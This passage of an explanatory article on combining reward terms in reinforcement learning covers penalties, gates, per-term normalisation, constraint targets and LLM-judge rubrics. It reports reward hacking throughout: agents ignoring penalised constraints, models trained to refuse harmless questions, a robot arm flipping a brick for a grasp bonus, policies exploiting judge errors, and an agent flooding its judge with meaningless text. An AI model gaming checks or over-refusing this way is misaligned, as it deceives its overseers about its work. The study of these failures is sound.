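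Google Cloud warns that if users write a constraint as a penalty, with the objective equal to the score minus w times the penalty, AlphaEvolve may get a higher total by ignoring the constraint. The designers meant to forbid violations, but the penalty only subtracts from the total.

A program that plans delivery routes might earn 1 point per parcel and lose 5 points for each driver who works past the legal limit. If one driver's overtime delivers eight more parcels, breaking the limit adds 8 − 5 = 3 points. With a penalty of 10, that breach would lower the score, but a longer shift that delivers twelve more parcels would still add 2 points. If no driver could deliver more than 40 extra parcels, a penalty above 40 would make every breach lower the score.

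A finite weight can therefore close this kind of loophole completely if the designers know the largest possible gain from a breach and the evaluator catches every breach. If it catches only half of them, a 10-point penalty deducts an average of 5 points per breach, and the eight-parcel breach again increases the expected reward. The penalty then has to exceed the largest possible gain divided by the detection rate.

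It is harder to stop the search assistant from trading correctness for fewer searches, because skipping a search always avoids the 0.1 penalty but only lowers the chance of a correct answer, sometimes by very little. When that chance barely changes, skipping still raises the expected reward, even with a large weight on correctness.

Google Cloud recommends raising the penalty weight substantially. If the behaviour persists, it suggests stating in the problem description that solutions that break the constraint are invalid whatever their score. The language model that proposes programs reads this description, so the statement may steer it away from such solutions. But the objective would still reward a breach unless the evaluator also rejected it.

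The guide covers a related problem in which AlphaEvolve raises one part of the score and neglects the others. Google Cloud recommends lowering that part's weight and expects users to need two or three trial runs to find good values. This advice conflicts with Verma's view that tuning is futile. Neither source settles the disagreement, because the guide gives only general advice and reports no runs. The delivery example suggests that both can be right, since tuning can work when the gain from a breach has a known limit and fail when a policy can give up correctness a little at a time.

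### Refusing as the safe bet

A reward can also favor cautious responses. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions paired with images and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward used each question's risk label and checked whether the response contained a refusal phrase, with small terms for length and repetition. It did not check what an answer said or whether the answer matched the image.

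| Question | Score for refusing | Score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

Yao and colleagues deliberately made the scores lopsided to test whether training would exploit them. Refusing a harmless question scores 3 points less than answering it, while answering a risky one scores 6 points less than refusing it. If a model can't distinguish the two kinds, it scores higher on average by refusing whenever the chance of risk is above one in three.

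The main training set contained 415 harmless questions and 234 risky ones (36 percent of the total). On this mix, refusing everything earns an average of +0.12 and answering everything earns −0.12, even though most of the questions should be answered. The paper's text gives the mix as 70 to 30, at which answering everything would score higher. A small change in the training data can therefore reverse which of these policies earns more.

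Yao and colleagues judged the results with a much larger model that was not used to supply the training reward. Reinforcement learning raised the reward of the smallest model they trained, which had 2 billion parameters, but lowered its response quality by 0.98 points on a ten-point scale. The judge classified 42.6 percent of that model's responses as reward hacking, compared with 18.3 percent for a model with 32 billion parameters. However, it still rated 54.9 percent of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses worse than those from before training.

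The reward was the same for every model size, so the score table can show which behaviour is rewarded but not how far a given model will shift towards it. The measured hacking rates also depend on the judge. Yao and colleagues instructed it to count unnecessary refusals, generic answers and short stock refusals as hacking, and they did not check its ratings against a large set of human ratings. The judge and the trained models come from the same family, Qwen3-VL.

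A revised reward partly tests re-weighting. Yao and colleagues changed the scores for refusing and answering, halved them, and added a term for using words that appear in a reference answer. Hacking fell to 25.5 percent in the smallest model and 11.9 percent in the largest.

| Question | Revised score for refusing | Revised score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.0 |
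| Ambiguous | −0.2 | +0.5 |

The new scores alone barely affect whether refusing an uncertain question is the better choice. Refusing now gives the higher expected score when the chance of risk exceeds 36 percent, up from 33 percent. Most of the improvement on clearly labelled questions therefore probably came from the added term, which rewarded answers with relevant content. The experiments introduced the new scores and the added term together, so they cannot separate the two effects.

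Ambiguous questions are a clearer case because the revision reversed the incentive. Refusing one scored 1.5 points more than answering it under the original reward, but less under the revised one. When Yao and colleagues added ambiguous questions to the training and test sets, hacking in the smallest model still rose by 5.1 points under the revised reward, compared with 5.5 under the original. In the second-smallest model, the increase was 3.3 points, down from 6.1.

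Yao and colleagues attribute the extra hacking on ambiguous questions to the reward design rather than the difficulty of the questions. The result for the smallest model fits that explanation poorly, because reversing the incentive to refuse should have removed most of the effect if that incentive had been the main cause.

A third reward gave a bonus for mentioning objects in the image and a penalty for words that neither the reference answer nor the list of objects supported. The check only matched words, so a response could earn the bonus by naming objects without using them to answer. Hacking was 2.2 to 3.4 points higher than under the second reward at all four model sizes, though with 320 test questions, each difference on its own is within the range of chance. In the inequality, adding a term that a policy can satisfy without doing the task increases G.

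### Progress bonuses collected without finishing

In a robotics experiment, an agent also stayed put to keep collecting a progress bonus. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Rewarding only a completed stack taught the arm nothing, because random movements almost never stacked the bricks. The team therefore added rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, alongside 1.00 for a completed stack.

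The agent collects these amounts at every step it stays in the rewarded state, and each attempt lasts 150 steps. Popov and colleagues report that in one failed design the agent did not stack the bricks, because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 steps remain and the arm is holding the brick. Holding on earns 0.25 per step, or 25 in total. Trying to stack takes ten steps with no reward, then earns 1 per step for the remaining 90 steps if it works and nothing if it fails. Stacking therefore earns more on average only if it succeeds more than about 28 percent of the time. A skilled arm should stack, but an arm that is still learning earns more by holding on, so it gets no practice at stacking.

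The weights are sensible for a finished policy, since stacking gives four times as much reward per step as grasping. But training favors whatever earns the most reward with the policy's current abilities, so a bonus that is harmless once the policy can stack can keep it from learning to stack.

Popov and colleagues completed the task with a smoother set of bonuses. While the arm held the brick, its reward rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the brick neared the stacking position, so approaching the stack gave more reward than holding still. They also trained the arm with the stacking reward alone by starting practice attempts from points along a successful run, including some with the brick already close to its target. The arm could then reach the goal by chance, which the bonuses had been added to make possible.

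In a better-known failure from the same project, the agent flipped the brick over without picking it up. Popov and colleagues counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which they believed was possible only if the arm was holding it. But they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, so flipping it raised that point high enough to earn the bonus.

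*Specification gaming*, a 2020 Google DeepMind post, describes the reward as depending on the height of the brick's bottom face. In a reply to a comment on the LessWrong copy, a co-author explains that the bonus was a fixed amount for clearing the 3-centimetre mark. If the reward had grown with height, lifting the brick would have earned more than flipping it. With a fixed bonus, the two earned the same, and flipping was easier.

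The flip was a verifier failure, because the check counted a grasp that had not happened. The failure to stack occurred even though the grasp was measured correctly, and it came from the size and timing of the rewards. A better height measurement would have fixed only the flip.

Dharna and colleagues collect further cases of agents repeatedly taking progress bonuses. In the NetHack Challenge held at a 2021 conference, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels of the dungeon and killed monsters there for points. In a test based on the strategy game StarCraft II, agents earned points for damaging enemy units, some of which have regenerating shields. The agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of destroying the units.

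After researchers closed the shield loophole, the StarCraft agents found a way to break the simulator. This supports Verma's view that a patch can move the exploit elsewhere, although the new exploit was in the simulator and changing the weights would not have prevented it.

Dharna and colleagues also describe an agent learning to play Pokémon Red that earned a bonus whenever the screen looked sufficiently different from those it had seen before. The agent stopped exploring to stay near some animated water and flowers, which kept producing new images. Its designer, Whidden, raised the amount of difference a screen needed to count as new. The animations then no longer earned the bonus, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

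## Does combining the terms differently close the loopholes?

Weighted sums can be gamed because points from one term can make up for points lost in another. Changing how the terms are combined can make this harder. In the search assistant example, the careful strategy uses four searches and gets 40 percent of questions right. For each combining rule, the table gives the accuracy above which a one-search strategy with perfect citations and format gets a higher reward than the careful one.

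In the formulas, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, b is the points for citation and format (up to 0.5), and s is the number of searches.

| Rule | Formula | Careful (40% right) | Shortcut (10% right) | One search wins above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | c + b − 0.1s | 0.47 | 0.50 | 7% |
| Larger weight | 10c + b − 0.1s | 4.07 | 1.40 | 37% |
| Four free searches | c + b − 0.1 × max(0, s − 4) | 0.87 | 0.60 | 37% |
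| Minimum | min(c, citation, format) | 0.36 | 0.10 | 36% |
| Gate | c × (1 + b − 0.1s) | 0.428 | 0.14 | 31% |
| Gate on bonuses only | c × (1 + b) − 0.1s | 0.188 | 0.05 | 19% |
| Gate and larger weight | c × (10 + b − 0.1s) | 4.03 | 1.04 | 39% |

Every alternative stops the original shortcut, but none reaches 40 percent, so each still rewards some loss of accuracy. A reward for correctness alone would reach 40 percent but give no credit for citing sources or using fewer searches.

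### Larger weights and weights that change during training

Changing a term's weight does not always change the result of training in proportion. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with one reward term for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight in steps. The share of over-length answers barely changed at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. They attribute this to the fact that a model can learn to write less much sooner than it can learn to solve harder problems.

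A lopsided weighting can also damage training. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to write formal descriptions of business processes, and one of its rewards weighted three quality terms 3:1:1. With that reward, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters ended up producing similar outputs that mostly broke the rules, whatever the input. A Qwen model moved partly in the intended direction.

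Yuan and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training. Their method raises the weight of a term that lags behind the others, fluctuates or has stopped improving, and lowers the weight of one that is near its maximum. They developed it after a run with equal fixed weights in which total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 in five steps, entirely because of the format and length terms, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

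With adaptive weights, a Qwen model averaged 60.7 percent on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.5 percent under fixed weights and 55.9 percent before training. Its format score was 70.2, compared with 94.4 under fixed weights. On a second model, the accuracy gain over fixed weights was under 3 points. With this method, designers no longer directly control the trade-off rate between terms, and a term that lags only because its verifier is faulty would be given more weight.

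### Caps and thresholds

A cap limits how much one term can add or subtract. *MAGE* (2026) describes a capped length penalty for language agents that play games and carry out tasks. The penalty is zero up to half the maximum length, then rises linearly to 1 at the maximum. Success earns 10 points and failure loses 10, so avoiding the whole penalty can make up for at most a five-percentage-point drop in the success rate. Within that limit, the agent can still increase its reward by accepting a lower success rate to reduce the length penalty.

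A threshold pays a fixed amount once a measure reaches a set level:

r = 1 if x ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

A fixed reward for reaching a threshold removes any reward for going further. Under Liu and colleagues' length term, an answer of 500 tokens scores no more than one of 3,900. But a model can still gain reward by getting under the limit at the expense of correctness. In their runs on a smaller model, the length score was nearly perfect within about 100 steps, and correctness fell during that time. A fixed reward also makes the easiest way of reaching the threshold as valuable as the intended way, which is why flipping the Lego brick earned as much as lifting it.

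### The minimum or product of the terms

If the reward equals the lowest term, a surplus in one term cannot make up for a shortfall in another. But the terms need comparable scales, and improving any term except the lowest does not raise the reward. If one term stays at zero, every answer scores zero and the model has nothing to learn from.

For terms that are either 0 or 1, the product equals the minimum. With graded terms, a product allows proportional trades, so doubling the length score makes up for halving the task score. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares adding a length score to a task reward with multiplying the two. Adding the length score led to rapid shortening and a severe loss of performance, whatever its weight, and multiplying avoided this.

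Multiplying the terms may have a smaller advantage elsewhere. In *Self-Harmony* (2025), a sum and a product reached similar final accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, and training with the product was only slightly faster early on. The researchers had chosen the sum's weights so that it would nearly match the product when penalties are small. For example, penalties of 0.10 and 0.05 reduce a reward of 1 to 0.85 under the sum and 0.855 under the product. The two rules differ much more when a policy can change a term by a large amount, as it can with answer length.

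### Paying the other terms only for correct answers

A gate lets some terms pay only when another term, usually correctness, is satisfied. In the search assistant, the simplest version is

R = c × (1 + b − 0.1s)

The careful strategy now averages 0.40 × (1 + 0.27 + 0.20 − 0.40) = 0.428, and the shortcut averages 0.10 × (1 + 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.10) = 0.14. This assumes that the careful strategy cites equally well on right and wrong answers.

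The gate also removes the push towards fewer searches when every answer in a group is wrong, which a larger weight cannot do. Under the gate these answers all score zero, so the group has no effect.

But a correct answer after one search earns 1.40, while a correct answer from the careful strategy averages 1.07. The one-search strategy therefore earns more on average if it gets more than 0.428/1.40, or about 31 percent, of questions right. Increasing the correctness weight inside the gate to 10 raises this threshold to about 39 percent.

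*H²R* (2026) combines a gate with a cap in its reward for mathematical reasoning. A wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4), where p is a score for the reasoning process. Correct answers therefore score between 0.6 and 1, so a policy could give up at most 40 percent of its correct answers for better process scores and still raise its average reward.

Tests of gates give mixed results. Liu and colleagues gated their length term so that short answers earned credit only if correct. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy on the hardest benchmark, a set of competition problems called AIME, rose from 50.2 to 53.3 percent, but the share of over-length answers rose from 2.1 to 29.2 percent. Accuracy fell by about one point on three of the other four benchmarks.

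*H²R* reports accuracy of 45.65 percent with the full gate, 41.30 with a softer one and 39.13 with none. These figures equal 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so if the test had only 46 questions, the full gate led the softer one by two questions. The share of wrong answers with a high process score was 0 percent with the full gate, 18.7 with the softer one and 34.2 with none. The zero may simply mean that the gate had already set those scores to zero.

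*OpenReward* (2025) describes a model that learns to judge long answers with the help of tools. It is rewarded for using tools only when its final judgement is correct. Without this condition the model searched too much, and when only the final judgement was rewarded it searched too little, whereas Verma's agent searched too much when he rewarded correctness alone. Rewarding only the outcome does little to constrain how much a model searches, so it can search too much or too little. *OpenReward* does not claim that its condition eliminates reward hacking.

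### Verma's gate and its ablations

Verma's repaired reward uses a gate that opens gradually:

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × A

Here F1 is the word-overlap score and A is the weighted total of the other four terms. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0.5 at zero overlap to 0.731 at full overlap. The multiplier on A, F1 · σ(F1), is therefore 0 at an F1 of 0, 0.311 at 0.5 and 0.731 at 1.

Verma gives two reasons for preferring this to an on-off gate. The first is that it keeps the reward differentiable, but this matters little because GRPO never differentiates the reward function. The second is that a half-right answer with good evidence can score more than a half-right guess, which gives the policy something to learn from before its answers are fully correct.

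He then changed one part of the design at a time. These tests included Clip-Cov, a separate safeguard that limits the updates most likely to make the model's outputs less varied.

| Change | Outcome Verma reports |
|---|---|
| F1 only | Collapses, with excessive searching |
| No gate | "survives but worse / declines" |
| No Clip-Cov | Survives, but results zigzag and multi-step questions suffer |
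| Gate of constant strength | Worst of the four |

The ungated run survived, which suggests that the plain sum alone did not cause the original collapse. If Verma changed only the gate, that run still had Clip-Cov, which may be why it survived. The run with the gate but without Clip-Cov also survived, so either safeguard may have been enough. Verma concludes that gating improves the quality of training rather than preventing collapse. He reports these results as brief verdicts without scores, so they do not show how much accuracy the gate adds.

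Verma compared a finished gated agent with the published system that had beaten his first attempt. The gated agent was ahead on two of six benchmarks but behind by 5.7 points on average.

### What a gate leaves open

A gate removes both penalties and bonuses from wrong answers. Under either gate formula above, a completely wrong answer scores zero whether the agent ran one search or forty, so nothing discourages wasted searches on questions the agent can't answer. If the designer leaves the penalties outside the gate, wrong answers again score higher with fewer searches. In the example, the one-search strategy then wins at 19 percent accuracy instead of 31.

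Penalties inside the gate can also make a correct answer score lower than a wrong one. Under Verma's formula, a fully correct answer scores 1 + 0.731A, which is negative when A is below about −1.37. Even before its score turns negative, a less accurate answer can beat it. At A = −1.2, a fully correct answer scores 0.12 and an answer with an F1 of 0.7 scores 0.14.

Verma does not give the weights in A, so his agent may never have reached this range. With the search assistant's weights, A would fall below −1.37 only after 19 searches. A floor of −1 on A would prevent the problem at any number of searches.

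A gate increases the reward for exploiting flaws in the correctness term. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts an incorrect one-search answer with a citation and the right format. Under the plain sum, its score rises from 0.4 to 1.4. Under the gate, it rises from 0 to 1.4, because the false positive also makes the other terms count. Verma's correctness term has a known weakness, because F1 gives partial credit to answers that exact match rejects. In his audit of one benchmark where his agent lagged, the agent often retrieved the right evidence but gave an imprecise final answer. This is consistent with a policy that has learned to maximise overlap, but we cannot tell from the audit whether the reward caused it.

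Training also stalls if the policy almost never meets the gate's condition. At 1 percent accuracy, about 92 percent of groups of eight answers contain no correct one, and with an on-off gate the policy learns nothing from those groups. Verma warns of this problem with his own gate and suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

### Normalising each term separately

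Liu and colleagues change the step after scoring. Where GRPO normalises the summed reward, their method, GDPO, normalises each term within the group and then adds the results:

zᵢⱼ = (rᵢⱼ − meanⱼ) / spreadⱼ

Sᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + … + wₖzᵢₖ

Here i is the answer and j the term. GDPO then normalises S across the whole training batch.

GDPO recovers some of the information that a sum loses. Suppose the first of two answers satisfies neither of two terms. GRPO gives the pair −0.71 and +0.71 whether the second answer satisfies one term or both, while GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41 when the second answer satisfies both. In a test on calling software tools, averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8 percent accuracy against 30.2 for GRPO on a small model, and 40.9 against 39.2 on a larger one.

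The drawback is that each term's original scale is lost. Suppose the search assistant writes four answers to a question, all with supported citations and the right format. One answer is correct and took four searches, and the other three are wrong and took one search each.

| Answer | Plain sum | Normalised correctness | Normalised searches | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, four searches | 1.1 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
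| Each wrong answer, one search | 0.4 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

The correct answer clearly scores highest under the plain sum, but the four answers tie after normalising with equal weights. A weight of 0.1 on the normalised search score would restore the correct answer's lead. The weight would then be 0.1 per unit of spread within the group instead of 0.1 per search.

Verma tried normalising the five reward terms separately in four versions of his search agent and reports that none beat the gated sum. He argues that the terms rise and fall together in search tasks, so the separate signals partly cancel, and that correctness loses its dominance. The evidence is weaker than the "clean negative" he calls it, because he gives no measured score for two of the versions and a third ran out of memory at about step 213.

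Verma's method is his own variant, which he distinguishes from NVIDIA's GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) describes a search agent trained with NVIDIA's version, so Verma's result does not rule out GDPO for search.

Normalising and gating can work together. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, GDPO with the gate reached 57.7 percent on AIME. It was the only one of the four combinations to beat the untrained model's 55.4 percent, and 12.3 percent of its answers were too long.

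But normalising exposes another gap in the gate, which Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *CONCUR* with groups of eight answers. If all eight are correct, only the other terms rank them. When one of these answers has a length score just 0.01 below the rest, normalising gives it −2.47. A wrong answer gets −1.87 in a group where half the answers are correct and have full length scores. Normalising can therefore penalise a trivial difference in length more than an error.

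Leng and colleagues use a gate that caps each gated term at the main term's score when the main term is below one half. In their runs with GDPO, dropping the gated terms raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3.

Their correction adjusts the normalised scores as little as possible so that no answer with a higher main score gets a lower gated score. By default, it also gives equal gated scores to all answers with a perfect main score. Across three models, the correction beat seven existing methods on average. On mathematics, though, the length term then no longer favours a shorter correct answer over a longer one in the same group, so the correction removes the intended incentive for brevity along with the harmful pressure.

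No method of combining reward terms is best in every case. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) compared methods on three models. The most accurate method varied with the model, and the method that best enforced the length limit was not always the most accurate.

### Holding terms at a target

Designers can also set a target for each secondary term and maximise only the main one:

maximise J₀, subject to Jᵢ ≥ θᵢ for each secondary term i

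J is a term's average score under the policy and θ is its target. The usual training method turns this into a sum with changing weights, called Lagrange multipliers:

J₀ + λ₁(J₁ − θ₁) + … + λₖ(Jₖ − θₖ)

Training raises the weight λᵢ while term i is below its target and lowers it, but never below zero, while the term is above. Once a policy comfortably meets a target, extra points on that term add nothing to the reward, so the policy can't keep gaining from easy points as it could with a fixed weight.

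*Safe RLHF* (2023) applies the idea with two learned models, one that scores reward and one that scores cost. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a version for several learned reward models, each with its own minimum.

Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints in 2023 to avoid over-optimising reward models, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of their method. In this version, researchers first train policies to maximise a reward model's score without restraint. They plot those scores against scores from a trusted "gold" model to see how high the reward model's score can go before it stops tracking quality. They then train a new policy to reach that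 score while staying as close as possible to the original model. Finding the target score requires a trusted measure of quality.

In the search assistant, a designer could maximise correctness while limiting the average to 2.5 searches. With only the careful strategy and the shortcut available, the best policy uses each half the time and gets 25 percent of questions right. Each search saved lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, so the multiplier settles around 0.1, the same as the original penalty. The designer still loses accuracy, but the loss now comes from an explicit limit on searches instead of a guess about what a search is worth. The designer could instead minimise searches while holding accuracy at 38 percent, which would protect accuracy directly as long as the correctness term is sound.

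An average target does not control individual answers. A policy required to average 80 percent supported citations can omit them on the hardest questions, where readers may need them most, if it cites reliably on the easy ones.

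## What changes when a language model judges each term?

The combining rules in the previous section all take each term's score as given. Code can check whether an answer matches a reference or stays under a length limit, but it can't check whether a medical answer explains a risk clearly. Developers use a language model, usually called a judge, to verify qualities like this. The judge makes mistakes, and training can reward a policy for finding them.

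### How a rubric becomes a reward

Later work builds on the method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). For each prompt, a language model used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. During training, a judge compared each of the policy's answers with the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues use the normalised rubric score described earlier. With g = 1 for a criterion that the judge marks as met and g = 0 for one that it does not, the formula is

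R = [Σ wₖgₖ + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|

The first sum covers desirable criteria and the second covers undesirable ones.

A language model judge adds another way to raise the reward, because the weights multiply its verdicts, which can be wrong. If a rubric gives 5 points for stating the maximum dose of a drug, an answer that never states the dose still gets the points when the judge wrongly marks it as stated. Better judging would remove that false credit but would not help with attributes the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to measure these two problems separately.

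### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they did two otherwise identical runs, one with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B).

The reference was a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers but never supplied reward. On answers from the untrained policy, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92 percent of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science. The weak judge costs much less to run, which is one reason developers use judges like it.

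Mahmoud and colleagues track gaming during training with an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they list the criteria that the training judge marks as met but did not at the previous check. The rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject.

Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. The panel accepts the first, unanimously rejects the second and splits two to one against the third. Only the second counts as an incorrect credit, so the rate is 3/(5 + 3 + 2), or 30 percent. The calculation excludes any criterion that the judge had already credited at the previous check.

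| Subject | Judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, most of the late gains in credit were for things the panel found the answers did not do. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters received higher panel rewards, but their exploitation rates also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

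A rise in the share of new credits that are incorrect is better evidence of gaming than a high share. The policy writes a new answer at each check, so some criteria gain credit by chance, and a judge that often gives false credit will produce incorrect new credits even if the policy has learned nothing. But the share can rise because real improvements run out, even if false ones don't become more common.

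The low rates under the strong judge, 15 to 28 percent, are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. They scored each judge out of 100, averaging its performance on the experts' passes and fails. The panel models scored 79.4 to 81.3, the strong judge about 80, and the weak judge 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. By this measure the strong judge is as good as the panel, so some of the 15 to 28 percent may be disagreement between equally good graders. The comparison used other models' answers and different rubrics, so it tests general grading ability and cannot rule out mistakes that the panel and a training judge share.

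Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policies outside the training data, on 1,000 examples from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the responses.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 (peak) | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 (peak) |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

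According to the paper's text, the weak-judge run lost 25 percent of its gain after the peak, but the loss calculated from these scores is about 19 percent. Either way, the policy finished well above its starting point. Training with the weak judge improved the policy for 200 steps, but over the next 250 the judge rewarded changes that made it slightly worse.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a much larger later fall in *Rubric Dropout*, a related study that shares an author with Mahmoud's. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. On a hard subset of HealthBench, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On a science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points between its peak and step 600.

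Yang and colleagues point out that a judge that is stricter by a constant amount would lower the whole curve without bending it. They acknowledge that a stronger judge could still bend the curve if its errors changed as the policy changed. But late in training, the policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which makes a real loss of quality more likely.

### What the judges got wrong

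Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 incorrect credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining why the training judge was wrong, and a smaller model sorted these explanations into three kinds. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Kind of error | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | The criterion requires the dose and the reason for the limit, and the answer gives only the dose | 36.0% |
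| Treating something implied as stated | The answer says to see a doctor, and the judge infers a warning about side effects | 34.6% |
| Matching too loosely | The criterion concerns one drug interaction, and the answer discusses interactions in general | 29.4% |

The most common failure, at 32.9 percent of all cases, was giving credit for a two-part criterion when only one part was met. Splitting such criteria in two might remove many of these errors, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

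These errors arose on their own, so it is difficult to prove that any one of them drove the training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead planted a known bias in the reward. They added 0.5 to the judge's ordinary score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature: certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular layout. A policy that learned to show the feature in every answer could lose almost 0.5 of its ordinary score and still earn a higher total reward.

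They tried each bias on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned the feature while its ordinary score stalled or fell. The planted biases also hurt performance on other tests. On HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4, and training with a bias towards self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

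Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It began sooner when the feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training then reinforces the feature along with the good work, so the policy discovers the feature's separate reward earlier. In the other two runs, the bonus was available throughout but the policy never exploited it, perhaps because those features were too rare in its answers.

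### Changing the judge or the criteria

The choice of judge can affect a policy about as much as the training itself. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with the same rubrics and five different judges. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of marking each criterion. The trained policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model.

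In Mahmoud's study, the policy trained with the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the longest answers. Training raised the share of its answers that reached a 4,000-character limit from 4 percent to 97 percent. On a test that cut answers off at about that length, this policy scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. Much of this gap probably came from the cut-off, since all five policies beat the untrained model when the limit was much higher. Still, a judge that agrees well with experts on single criteria can evidently reward length when it scores a whole answer.

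With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, adding a length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. In that case, the extra length had increased the training judge's reward without improving the measured quality.

Using two judges helps only if the reward does more than average them. Liu, Harrington and colleagues found that policies trained on two judges separately scored 0.296 and 0.338, while a policy trained on the judges' average scored 0.307. The score rose to 0.347 when they set aside the roughly 5 percent of answers on which the judges disagreed most. Their best version, which also gave more weight to the judge whose score was more certain, reached 0.364.

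GPT-4o-mini assigned these HealthBench scores and was also one of the training judges, so it may favour habits learned in training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers, the best pair of judges scored only slightly higher than the best single judge, 0.412 against 0.406.

Yang and colleagues instead use rubric dropout, which removes a random 30 to 50 percent of the rubric's criteria at each training step. It scores all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion then raises the reward only some of the time. With about half the criteria removed, the drop on the science benchmark was 16.4 points instead of 21.5.

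Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it, which fits the paper's mathematics. Dropout changes the average advantage of one answer over another only by a constant factor. An exploit that the full rubric rewards therefore still raises the average reward, but the signal is noisier when the gain depends on a single criterion.

### An agent that overwhelmed its judge

In these studies the policy mostly wrote answers that looked better than they were. During training, a policy can also find inputs that make a judge fail altogether. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for agents that use simulated phone apps such as email and calendars. Its verifier uses code to check details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model to judge free text, such as the wording of a message.

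When Froger and colleagues used the verifier as a reward, the agent learned to exploit it in search tasks, where the verifier checks only the final message to the user. The agent filled that message with increasingly complicated code-like text, which the judge accepted although it contained no meaningful information. Froger and colleagues then added a check on the message's style, the same for every task. This stopped the exploit, and they report no further hacking in the follow-up experiments.

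The code checks did not protect the one field left to the language model. On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99 percent of the runs that the full verifier accepted were real successes, compared with 53 percent for a language model judging everything by itself. But the test covered only the kinds of behaviour in those runs, which came from agents built on various models, and training against the verifier produced a kind of message that ordinary agents would be unlikely to write. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) divides the judging of rubrics in a similar way, using code to check the criteria that have a definite answer.

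### When the rubric leaves something out

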